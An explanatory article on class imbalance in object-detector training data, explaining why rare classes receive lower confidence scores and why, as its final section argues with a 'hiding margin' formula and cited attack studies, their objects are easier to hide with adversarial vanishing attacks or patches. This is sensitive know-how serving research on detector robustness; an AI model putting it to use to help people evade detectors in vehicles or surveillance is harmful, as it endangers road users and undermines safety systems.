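# Rare Classes in Training Data and How Easily Objects Are Hidden from Detectors

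## What a detector does and how uneven its training data are

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and saying what and where each one is. Given a photograph of a street, for example, a program called an object detector returns a list of rectangles, or bounding boxes, each with a class, such as "car" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras, drones and inspection systems use detectors. Almost all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from a training set, a collection of images in which people have drawn the boxes and named the classes.

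Such collections are uneven. Street scenes contain many cars and few trams, so a detector trained on them learns from far more examples of cars. This imbalance is called class-frequency skew. A class is rare if it has few examples relative to the other classes in the same set, and frequent if it has many. Detectors tend to give rare classes lower confidence scores after training, and they report an object only if its score is high enough. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that objects of rare classes are easier to hide, whether someone hides them on purpose or a parked van happens to block the view.

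### From image to boxes

The first part of a detector, the backbone, converts an image's pixels into a grid of numerical features that represent the edges, textures and shapes at each place. The detector then lays a dense set of candidate boxes, called anchors, over this grid in preset sizes and proportions. A classifier scores each anchor for every class, and a second small network, the regressor, shifts and stretches the box to fit the object more closely. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2019) describes this sequence as the common pattern. Some designs add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all.

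Perhaps thirty boxes now surround the bus, with scores such as 0.62, 0.58 and 0.11, and thousands more lie on road and sky with scores near zero. The detector first discards every box whose score falls below a fixed detection threshold, say 0.3. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. If all goes well, the output contains one "bus" box, with a score of 0.62. Had the best bus box scored 0.28, the output would contain no bus, even though that box had the correct class and position.

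No single threshold is right for every use. *MF-YOLO*, a 2026 paper on finding small objects in drone images, used 0.001 in part of its accuracy tests. Tan, Lu and colleagues (2020) used 0.0001 in *Equalization Loss v2* for a dataset with very rare classes. Teli and Oh (2021) used 0.7 in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* to test whether a detector still found an object under attack. An object with a score of 0.05 counts as found in the first two papers and as missed in the third. Very low thresholds suit accuracy tests because these examine the whole ranked list of predictions. Working systems need a higher threshold, since a car that braked for every box scoring 0.001 would stop too often to be usable.

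The steps above describe a one-stage detector, such as SSD, RetinaNet or most members of the YOLO family. Two-stage detectors, the best known of which is Faster R-CNN, first use a region proposal network to score each anchor only on whether it contains an object of any kind. The highest-scoring regions go to a second network, which assigns the classes and refines the boxes. A two-stage detector can therefore miss an object either because the first network never proposes its region or because the second gives it too low a class score.

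Oksuz and colleagues wrote that all the best detectors of their time used NMS, but that is no longer the case. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that DETR and related transformer-based detectors predict a set of boxes directly. Their training pairs each real object with one prediction, so they don't need to remove duplicates afterwards. They still score their boxes, and a user still has to choose which scores to act on.

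### Overlap and average precision

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

If two 10-by-10-pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 80 square pixels and together cover 120, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 80/120, or 0.67. With a 5-pixel offset, the IoU falls to 50/150, or 0.33. Under a common testing rule, a predicted box is correct if its class is right and its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5. A box of the right class would therefore still count as correct if it were off by 2 pixels, but not by 5. The same 2-pixel error lowers the IoU much more for a small object than for a large one, which is one reason small objects are hard for detectors.

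Average precision (AP) grades a detector on one class. It combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects found. Suppose the test images contain four buses and the detector outputs five "bus" boxes. Going down the list from the highest score gives:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
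| 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using the highest precision reached at each level of recall or beyond. The first two buses add 0.25 each, the third adds 0.25 × 0.75, and the fourth, which the detector missed, adds nothing, so the AP is 0.69.

AP depends on the order of the scores, not their level. If all five scores were divided by ten, the AP would still be 0.69, but a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would report none of the three buses it found before. A class can therefore have a respectable AP even when its objects score too low to be reported.

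The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. If cars in the same test had an AP of 0.90, the mAP over the two classes would be about 0.79, even if there were far more cars than buses. Many tests also average over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues use the name mAP only for that second average, so mAP figures from different papers may not be comparable. The mean can also hide large differences between classes. In *MF-YOLO*, the baseline detector, YOLO11n, reached an mAP of 33.9% at an IoU of 0.5, but its AP was 77.6% for cars and 19.4% for awning-tricycles, which are three-wheelers with a canopy.

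### Counting the examples

The simplest measure of skew is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The ratio depends on whether one counts images or objects. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs on which researchers test many detectors, Teli and Oh list 64,115 training samples for person and 1,734 for stop sign, a ratio of 37. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) gives 257,253 people in COCO, about four times as many. The figures in Teli and Oh are almost certainly numbers of images in which the class appears, while the larger figure is a number of objects. COCO's rarest class has 198 objects, so the imbalance ratio by objects is about 1,300. People are the largest class by either count, and *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the collection, reports nearly 270,000 people among 886,000 outlined objects in the 2014 training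 and validation data.

A detector probably learns less from forty people in one photograph of a crowd than from forty photographs of one person each, because the people in the crowd share the same light, camera and background. In video, the same object can also appear in many frames. *VisDrone-ReID* (2026), a dataset for recognising the same individual across frames of drone footage, has 52,952 training pictures of 2,995 cars and 978 of 54 buses. A detector trained on such footage would have nearly a thousand examples of buses, drawn from only 54 vehicles.

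Its parent collection, VisDrone, is a standard test for detection from the air. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes drone images from 14 Chinese cities, with ten classes of object. The training set for still images contains 6,471 images, and cars outnumber awning-tricycles by more than 40 to 1. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) counted 353,550 boxes in that training set, with a median of 43 per image and a maximum of 914. In scenes this crowded, counting images instead of boxes would probably understate the skew, since an image with sixty cars would count the same as an image with one.

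Driving data are no more even. KITTI is a long-established set of images from a camera on a car. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) gives the number of objects in a random training split of 5,984 KITTI images:

| Class | Objects | Cars for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 23,174 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 3,630 | 6 |
| Van | 2,344 | 10 |
| Cyclist | 1,291 | 18 |
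| Truck | 900 | 26 |
| Miscellaneous | 802 | 29 |
| Tram | 410 | 57 |
| Person sitting | 172 | 135 |

Cars make up 71% of the objects. Pedestrians, cyclists and seated people, whom a driver most needs to avoid, together make up less than a sixth.

LVIS has much rarer classes than any of these. Its version 1.0 has 1,203 classes, with about 1.3 million objects in some 100,000 training images. Researchers call a dataset of this shape, with a few frequent classes and many rare ones, long-tailed. Tan and colleagues give the three groups into which LVIS sorts its classes by the number of training images that contain them:

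- rare, 1 to 10 images;
- common, 11 to 100 images;
- frequent, more than 100 images.

The stop sign class has 1,734 images in COCO. This makes it one of COCO's less frequent road classes, but it would fall well inside the frequent group of LVIS. "Rare" therefore means different things in different datasets, and a finding about COCO's rarer classes may not apply to a class with five images.

### Too much background

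A second imbalance, between objects and background, is easy to confuse with skew between classes. During training, the detector compares its anchors with the boxes people drew. In RetinaNet, for example, an anchor whose IoU with a real object exceeds 0.5 becomes an example of that object's class, and one below 0.4 becomes an example of background. An image with a handful of objects can yield millions of background examples. The imbalance would exist even if every class had the same number of objects. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) attributes it to the large space a detector has to search rather than the makeup of the data.

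Detectors have for years had ways to handle the excess of background examples. Detectors in the R-CNN family train their final network on a random sample of 16 object boxes and 48 background boxes from each image. RetinaNet uses focal loss, which multiplies each example's contribution to the training error by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the detector gives to the right answer. With γ set to 2, a patch of sky that the detector labels correctly with probability 0.9 contributes one hundredth of what it would otherwise. Neither method accounts for imbalance among the object classes, such as cars outnumbering trams. Sixteen object boxes drawn at random from a street scene will mostly be cars, and Oksuz and colleagues noted that this kind of imbalance had received much less study.

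### Ways of going unseen

An object may escape a detector because it is behind something else, in shadow, far away, or similar in colour to its surroundings. This ordinary concealment involves no computation. VisDrone's labels record occlusion, the partial covering of one object by another, because it is so common in city scenes.

A hiding attack is deliberate and targets a detector already in use. The attacker computes a change to the image or the object that makes the detector miss the object. Nguyen and colleagues call this "object vanishing" and describe methods that lower the class score or the objectness score, or raise the score for background. The change may be a faint disturbance spread over the whole image, or a visible pattern, called an adversarial patch, on or near the object. Van Etten, for example, overlaid computed patches on buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone images.

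Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained detector has a fault built in. If the fault occurs only when a chosen trigger appears in the image, the poisoning is a backdoor. Skew might matter differently for poisoning, because the attacker is changing the training data, which contain few examples of a rare class.

### Rarity and what comes with it

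Teli and Oh attacked five COCO classes and found that, as the disturbance grew, the most frequent class, person, was the hardest to hide and the rarest, stop sign, was the easiest. But a stop sign also differs from a person in shape, colour and setting, and five classes are too few to show whether rarity itself makes a class easier to hide or other differences matter more.

Object size is the most obvious alternative to rarity as an explanation for poor detection. In *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset with 12 classes, the two with the fewest labelled boxes are animals and a residual group of pedestrians, and both are also among the smallest objects in the set. If a detector did badly on them, the cause might be too few examples or too few pixels per object. *A systematic study of the foreground-background imbalance problem in deep learning* (Gu and Konz, 2023) compared the two effects by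 reducing the share of the image that objects occupy, either by making the objects smaller or by having fewer of them. In most cases, making them smaller hurt performance more. These experiments concern imbalance between objects and background, so they do not settle which effect matters more when one object class is rarer than another, but they do show that object size matters as well as the number of examples.

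Buses are also rare in training data but detected relatively well. In the drone footage used for *VisDrone-ReID*, they make up only 54 of the 7,486 individuals in the training set. Yet in *MF-YOLO*, the baseline detector's AP on VisDrone's still images was 57.2% for buses, second only to cars, and 20.3% for bicycles. This is probably because buses are large and look like little else on the road. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which the class with the fewest examples had one of the best detection results, and they concluded that nobody yet knew why some classes do worse than others. All these results are for undisturbed images, so they don't show whether rarity also makes an object easier to hide. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary the number of training examples for a class, keep its size, shape and surroundings the same, and then try to hide it.

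## How rarity in training lowers a class's scores

Rarity can lower an object's score before anyone tries to hide it, and much of the effect follows from the arithmetic of training. For each candidate box, a detector's classifier computes one number per class, the logit. Many detectors turn each logit z into a score p with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01.

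### Where the score settles

A training box with a tram in it is a positive example for the class "tram", and a box with anything else in it is a negative one. Training reduces the loss, which for this class is −log p on a positive example and −log(1 − p) on a negative one, where log is the natural logarithm. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit z is p − 1 for a positive and p for a negative. Training moves z against the slope, so each positive pushes z up in proportion to 1 − p and each negative pushes it down in proportion to p.

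Suppose that the detector's features carry no information about trams, so that every box gets the same tram score. Training then settles where the upward and downward pushes are equal:

positives × (1 − p) = negatives × p

p = positives / (positives + negatives)

With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the score settles at 0.01, where each side of the first equation equals 9.9. With 500 of each, it settles at 0.5, even though the trams are the same and only the number of examples differs.

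Real features do carry information, and this changes how much the skew matters. Suppose that some visual pattern, such as a pair of overhead wires, appears more often in tram boxes than in other boxes. An ideal classifier would give a box with that pattern these scores:

| How much more often the pattern appears with trams | Score, 10 positives to 990 negatives | Score, 500 to 500 |
|---|---|---|
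| Equally often | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 80 times | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 times | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The logit is 4.6 lower in the skewed set in every row, because informative features add to the logit without removing the part that comes from the counts. In the last row, however, this lowers the score by only 0.01. An unmistakable tram still scores well even when trams are rare in training, while the score of a blurred or distant one falls much more.

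### The same effect with softmax

Other detectors use softmax, which divides a total probability of 1 among the classes:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_C))

The slopes have the same form as before, so without useful features, each class's probability settles at its share of the training examples. The logits of two classes then differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their counts. In COCO, 37 times as many images contain a person as contain a stop sign, so the logits of these two classes would differ by about 3.6.

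With softmax, the background is usually a separate class that competes with every object, whereas a detector rarely has to choose between a stop sign and a person. A stop sign's score starts 3.6 units further below the background's than a person's does, so the evidence for it in the image would have to be 37 times as strong as for a person to reach the same odds.

The usual way to undo the shift is to subtract the logarithm of each class's prior (its share of the training examples) from its logit. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the prior times the probability of such an image within the class, so the subtraction should give the scores of a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the classifier must be calibrated for this to work,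 meaning, for example, that predictions with a probability of 30% are right 30% of the time.

The prior a network learns often doesn't match the class shares in its training data. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) estimated an image classifier's learned prior by averaging its predicted probabilities over the training set. They used a version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, with an imbalance ratio of 200. The learned prior was higher than the true share for the frequent classes and lower for the others, so the logarithm of the count ratio understated how much rarity lowered a class's scores. The classifier labeled whole images, and the size of the discrepancy may be different in detectors.

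### Every car is a negative for "tram"

The negatives in the worked example were "anything else", but in a real training set many of them are objects of other classes. *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of rare classes on this. In the version of LVIS used in the paper, which has 1,230 classes, a box containing a car is one positive for "car" and one negative for each of the other 1,229 classes.

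Tan and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, and measured how strongly positive and negative examples changed the classifier's weights for each class. On average, positives had the larger effect for frequent classes, but negatives did for rare ones. When they stopped objects of other classes from lowering rare classes' scores during training, AP for rare classes rose from 7.2 to 11.3 and AP for frequent classes barely changed, which is good evidence that these negatives cause some of the harm. Even with this change, they reported that rare classes tended to get lower scores than frequent ones.

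Counting examples shows only roughly how strongly training pushes a class's scores up or down, since thousands of easy negatives with scores near zero may matter less than a few hard positives. In *Equalization Loss v2*, Tan and colleagues instead added up the pushes on each class over all of training and divided the upward total by the downward total. The ratio was close to 1 for frequent classes and close to 0 for rare ones.

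Tan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Equalization Losses*, found the same pattern in one-stage and two-stage detectors, image classifiers, and networks that label every pixel. The downward pushes on scores were also smaller for rare classes than for common ones, because the networks hardly ever predicted rare classes and so had little to correct. But the upward pushes shrank even more.

On COCO, by contrast, the ratio was close to 1 for all 80 classes, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign of balanced training. This suggests that stop signs in COCO aren't affected as the rarest LVIS classes are. It doesn't rule out the shift of 3.6, because a ratio of 1 shows only that the upward and downward pushes cancel, which can happen at a low score as well as at a high one. In the worked example, the pushes were equal at 9.9 each, and the score was still 0.01.

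Since the downward push is proportional to p, objects that resemble a class lower its scores the most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Class Suppression Loss for Long-Tail Object Detection*, give the example of eye masks, which are rare in LVIS, and sunglasses, which are frequent. A pair of sunglasses is likely to get a fairly high score for "eye mask", so it pushes that class down hard, whereas a horse barely affects it. Some of this push is useful, because without it the detector might report every pair of sunglasses as an eye mask.

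This suggests that rarity lowers scores more for classes with common lookalikes. *Relieving Long-tailed Instance Segmentation via Pairwise Class Balance* (2022) offers some support. It relies on an earlier finding that a class's average score rises with its number of training examples, and compares correcting scores after training with each class's average score against correcting them with a table of which classes the detector mistook for which. The table gave about 10% higher AP on rare classes in a test where it was built from the true labels. Buses, a rare class with few lookalikes, had good results in drone images, which fits the same pattern.

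### Small weights and low ranks

The classifier computes the logit of class j from a list of features h:

z_j = w_j · h + b_j

Here w_j is a list of weights, one per feature, and b_j is a constant. If the weights are close to zero, the logit stays near b_j whatever the box contains. A rare class may therefore start with a low score that barely rises even when the object is in plain view.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Classifier Imbalance for Long-tail Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax*, measured the overall size, or norm, of these weights in a Faster R-CNN detector. When they trained the detector on COCO, the norm was between 0.75 and 1.25 for every object class. When they trained it on LVIS, the norm rose with the number of training examples and was close to zero for the rarest classes. The detector gave the right class to 46% of candidate boxes for classes with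 more than 1,000 examples, 25% for those with 100 to 1,000, 2.5% for those with 10 to 100, and none for those with fewer than 10.

To test whether the weights were the cause, Li and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only this last layer, with a method that made classes compete mainly with others of similar size. AP for LVIS's rare classes rose from 4.1 to 17.7, compared with only 5.8 after the same amount of extra ordinary training. The features were therefore good enough to detect many rare objects that the original classifier missed.

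Results on LVIS alone can't rule out that its rare classes are simply harder to recognise. In the same paper, Li and colleagues also built a long-tailed version of COCO by discarding images and labels. On the classes left with few examples, AP was 0.1 with ordinary training and 13.0 with their method. Detectors normally do far better on these COCO classes, so the loss of examples is the most likely cause of the low scores.

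Low scores can also push correct predictions out of an accuracy test. The standard LVIS test counts only the 300 highest-scoring predictions in each image, over all classes together. Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, raised this limit to 10,000 without changing the detector:

| Predictions allowed per image | AP, rare | AP, common | AP, frequent |
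|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12.6 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 29.7 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | 25.0 | 30.1 |

The detector had found many rare objects and classified them correctly, but scored them too low to reach the top 300. Raising the limit narrowed the gap between rare and frequent classes from 16.0 points to 10.3, so more than a third of the gap came from how scores compared across classes. On COCO, a similar change raised AP by only 0.1.

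A fixed detection threshold has a similar effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Classification Calibration for Long-tail Instance Segmentation*, tested a Mask R-CNN detector on LVIS with a threshold of 0.05 and again with none:

| Training examples per class | AP, threshold 0.05 | AP, no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 to 100 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
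| More than 1,000 | 25.1 | 27.0 |

The 0.05 threshold removed more than half of the AP for classes with 10 to 100 examples, but about a fourteenth for the most frequent classes. In a 2020 follow-up, *The Devil is in Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues note that softmax over 1,230 classes lowers scores in general because so many classes share the total. That explains why 0.05 is a high threshold on LVIS, but not why it removes so much more of the AP for rare classes than for frequent ones.

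### Biased scores and poor features

A rare class can score low for two reasons. The features may distinguish the object well enough, but the classifier gives the class too little weight. Adjusting the scores or retraining the last layer can fix this. The other possibility is that the detector has seen too few examples to learn what the class looks like. If all ten training pictures of a vulture show it on a bare branch, for example, the detector may respond to the branch. Adjusting the scores will not help it recognise a vulture on the ground. It needs more varied pictures, or features learned from other data.

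Either cause could operate in the part of a two-stage detector that finds objects or in the part that classifies them. On LVIS, the problem is mostly in classification. Wang and colleagues show a cargo ship and a vulture, from classes with 7 and 4 training examples. The region proposal network drew good boxes around both, with high objectness scores, but neither object appeared in the final output. In their 2019 report, they compared the same design trained on COCO and on LVIS. The share of objects covered by proposals dropped modestly, from 55.9% on COCO to 51.0% on LVIS, but AP fell from 32.8 to 18.0.

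They then gave each proposed box its true class and measured AP again. AP rose from 0 to 39.7 for classes with fewer than 10 examples, but only from 27.0 to 29.3 for those with more than 1,000. The 39.7 figure comes from just 67 classes, and it is an upper limit on what a better classifier could achieve because true labels also remove most false alarms. The test still shows that the detector could locate these rare objects, but not which of the two causes made it misclassify them.

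The retraining and ranking experiments help to separate the effects of biased scores and poor features. Li and colleagues raised rare AP by more than 13 points without changing the features, so biased scores must have caused much of the loss. But rare classes still trailed frequent ones by 12 points, 17.7 to 29.5. In Dave and colleagues' test, a gap of 10 points remained after rare predictions no longer had to compete for places. AP depends only on the order of a class's scores, so raising them all together could not have recovered those points. Poor features are a likely reason, although weak weights can also disturb the order within a class, and some rare classes may be hard for other reasons.

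Image classifiers provide more direct evidence of poor features. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) reports that the features of test images from rare classes remain widely scattered, so two images of the same class can have very different features. The correction by Bayes' rule assumes that a class's training images are representative of its test images, which may not be true when there are only five training images.

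The shortage of examples also makes biased scores harder to correct. Dave and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each class to convert the detector's scores into estimates of how often it was right. They measured the result with a version of AP that ranks the predictions of all rare classes in one list. This AP was 16.1 before correction. Corrections fitted to the few training images, which the detector had already learned from, lowered it to between 12.4 and 14.4, depending on the method. As an experiment, they also fitted corrections to the test images, which can't be done in practice. This raised the AP to between 22.2 and 24.6, so the scores could be corrected, but the training images gave the wrong correction.

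A larger network doesn't help rare classes much while the scores remain biased. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, replacing a modest detector with a much larger one raised AP for frequent classes from 29.3 to 36.0, while AP for rare classes stayed at about 4. With a loss that removed most of the downward pushes on rare classes, the larger detector did better on those classes too, with an AP of 23.4 against 18.6 for the smaller one. The larger network's features were evidently somewhat useful for rare objects, but the classifier made little use of them under ordinary training.

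### The accuracy gap, then and now

The gap between LVIS's rare and frequent classes was very large in detectors trained in the ordinary way in 2020 and 2021:

| Tested by | Detector and backbone | LVIS version | AP, rare | AP, common | AP, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 19.9 | 25.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 19.7 | 29.3 |
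| Wang and colleagues | Cascade R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 27.4 |

The two Mask R-CNN rows give scores for object outlines and the other two give scores for boxes, so small differences between rows mean little. The scores for rare classes may also be too high. LVIS's annotators didn't check every image for every class, and the test ignores false alarms for a class in images where its presence is unknown. Tan and colleagues noted in 2020 that most false alarms for rare classes therefore go uncounted.

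Rebalancing had narrowed the gap considerably by then. The strongest detector in Li and colleagues' paper reached 29.4 on rare classes and 40.9 on frequent ones. Some bias remained four years later, when *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (2024) reported gains of up to 8.6% on LVIS's rare classes from adjusting the scores of trained detectors, without further training.

Many of the strongest recent detectors are open-vocabulary detectors, which match regions of an image to written names and usually learn from very large collections of images with captions or labels from many sources. This could reduce both causes of low scores, because the detector sees more varied examples and no longer needs a separate set of weights learned only from a class's own few boxes. Such a detector may well do as well on LVIS's rare classes as on its frequent ones. The detectors in the table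 were pretrained on much narrower collections, such as ImageNet or COCO, so their results are weak evidence about whether the gap persists in open-vocabulary detectors.

A detector that scores as well on LVIS's rare classes as on its frequent ones has not necessarily overcome rarity, because the frequency groups count only the images in LVIS's own training set. Vultures are rare by that count, but the web has a great many captioned photographs of them. If a detector learned from those photographs, vultures were not rare in its training. Measuring the effect of skew in such a detector would also require counting examples in the pretraining data, which developers often don't publish.

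Broad pretraining probably helps least where the images look unlike ordinary photographs, or where a class is rare everywhere. Drone images are one such case, and the differences between classes' scores on them were still wide in 2026. *MF-YOLO*, for example, reported a 58-point gap in AP between cars and awning-tricycles. Its detector was a compact model without open-vocabulary pretraining, so a larger one would probably do better on both classes. Rarity alone also doesn't explain the gap, because awning-tricycles are easy to confuse with the other three-wheelers in the same images.

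## Why a low score makes an object easier to hide

An attacker must lower an object's confidence score below the detection threshold to hide it. Objects of rare classes tend to start closer to the threshold because having few training examples lowers their scores. How much the attacker must change the image depends on how far the score has to fall and how quickly it falls as the image changes.

### The hiding margin

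For an object with score s and a detector with threshold τ, the hiding margin is

g = log s − log τ

It is positive if the detector reports the object and zero if the score is exactly at the threshold. Let b be the slope of the margin, meaning the amount by which g falls per unit of change to the image, in the direction that lowers it fastest. If the slope stayed the same all the way down, the smallest change that hides the object would be

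r ≈ g / b

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and two objects score 0.9 and 0.45. Their margins are log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 and log(0.45/0.3) = 0.41. If b is the same for both, hiding the object at 0.9 takes about 2.7 times as much change as hiding the other. But if b is three times smaller for the object at 0.45, hiding that object takes about 11% more change. An object that scores 0.25 has a negative margin, so the detector already misses it without an attack.

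A high detection threshold makes low-scoring objects especially easy to hide. At a threshold of 0.05, the margins of the same two objects are 2.89 and 2.20, a ratio of about 1.3. At 0.4, they are 0.81 and 0.12, a ratio of almost 7.

Attack studies usually fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make, and an attack can't hide an object that needs a larger change. If the budget is large enough to hide objects with both small and large margins, the difference in margins doesn't affect the attack success rate.

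### Why the slope varies

The slope b depends partly on the score. If a detector uses the sigmoid function and the logit falls at a steady rate as the image changes, the logarithm of the score s falls at that rate multiplied by 1 − s. This factor is 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 0.55 for a score of 0.45. The margin of a confident object therefore falls slowly at first and faster later, so g / b overestimates the change needed to hide it.

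A curvature term, κ, corrects for some of this. It measures how the slope changes along the way and is negative if the fall speeds up. The estimate becomes

r ≈ 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

The table compares the two estimates with the exact answer at a threshold of 0.3. One unit is the change to the image that lowers the logit by 1.

| Score | g / b | With curvature | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
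| 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The object with a score of 0.9 needs 4.7 times as much change to be hidden as the one with a score of 0.45. Rarity alone could produce this difference. The odds at a score of 0.45 are 11 times lower than at 0.9, and an ideal classifier's odds would fall by the same factor if the ratio of positive to negative training examples were 11 times lower.

Real classifiers may depart from this because the weights for rare classes can also be smaller, as Li, Wang and colleagues found on LVIS. Small weights lower the score, but they also make the logit respond less to the image. Suppose an object's features add 5 to a constant of −2, giving a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95. Halving the weights lowers the logit to 0.5 and the score to 0.62. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a logit of −0.85, so the logit now has to fall by 1.35 instead of 3.85 to hide the object. But the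 same change to the features now lowers the logit half as much. The change needed, measured by how far it would have lowered the original logit, therefore drops from 3.85 to 2.70. The object is easier to hide, but the change needed is only 30% smaller, although the logit is 65% closer to the threshold.

Hiding one box may not be enough either. The bus in the earlier example had boxes scoring 0.62 and 0.58. If an attack hides only the higher one, non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the other, and the detector still reports a bus. The margin of the best box therefore underestimates how hard it is to hide an object with several strong boxes.

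### A test on pedestrians

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, tested whether the estimate with curvature predicts how hard it is to hide a person. They fine-tuned YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, separately on driving images from BDD100K and on pedestrian images from EventPed, which include night scenes and partly hidden people. For each image, they calculated the estimate for every detected person and kept the smallest, because they counted an attack as successful once any one person disappeared. They ran two attacks for up to 500 steps and recorded the first successful step.

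Both attacks change the whole image slightly. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that best serves the attacker's aim. TOG (targeted objectness gradient) also works in steps, but it aims at the objectness score. The rank correlations between the estimate and the number of steps, where 1 would mean identical orderings, were:

| Attack | BDD100K | EventPed |
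|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.975 | 0.922 |
| TOG | 0.607 | 0.701 |

A breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives slightly higher values for EventPed, 0.929 and 0.735, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The estimate clearly contains information about how much effort an attack will need. The very high figures for PGD are not very surprising, since PGD moves down much the same slope that the estimate measures. TOG is a harder test, and on BDD100K its correlation fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three, perhaps because the estimate is based only on the easiest person to hide and leaves out how the others affect the attack.

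Xu and colleagues did not report how well the confidence score would have predicted the effort on its own. This matters for rare classes because a class with low scores would probably be easy to hide if most of the differences between images came from g, but low scores might matter little if most came from b. The experiment also compared only images of people, so it doesn't show whether margins are comparable across classes. A tram with a margin of 0.4 might be harder to hide than a person with the same margin.

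### Confidence in five detectors

In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, Li and Shafto (2024) covered many more classes. They attacked five detectors trained on COCO. Unusually, they changed the pixels of one object to disrupt the detection of another that did not overlap it. They used vanishing attacks to make the detector miss the target, mislabeling attacks to change the target's predicted class, and untargeted attacks to increase the detector's errors across the whole image. For each combination of detector and attack, they drew 4,000 test images and picked a target at random from the correctly detected objects. They used a detection threshold of 0.3, as in the worked example.

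Targets with lower confidence were easier to disrupt in all 15 combinations, but the strength of the effect varied a great deal. The table uses the coefficients that Li and Shafto report to show how many times higher the odds of success are for a target with a confidence of 0.45 than for one at 0.9. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabeling | Untargeted |
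|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| SSD | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| RetinaNet | 4.0 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The effect is smallest for vanishing attacks on YOLOv3, which targeted the objectness score in this experiment. YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by the class probability to get its confidence score, so the logarithms of the two add up in the hiding margin. An object with a low class probability can therefore be hidden with a smaller drop in objectness. But an attack that drives objectness close to zero hides objects of every class, even those with high class probabilities.

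These results don't prove that low confidence itself makes an object easier to disrupt, because Li and Shafto did not set the confidence of their targets. Objects at 0.45 are probably smaller, more distant or more often partly hidden than objects at 0.9, and any of these differences could help the attacker for reasons other than confidence. The analysis of confidence did not control for them.

The researchers also examined class accuracy, meaning how well each detector performs on the target's class in COCO. If class accuracy affected hiding only through confidence, it should make no difference among targets with equal confidence. The researchers report that, after controlling for confidence, higher class accuracy lowered the success rate in 5 combinations, raised it in 4, and had no significant effect in the other 6. In their detailed results, however, only 3 of the 5 negative effects meet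 their own standard of significance, a p-value below 0.05.

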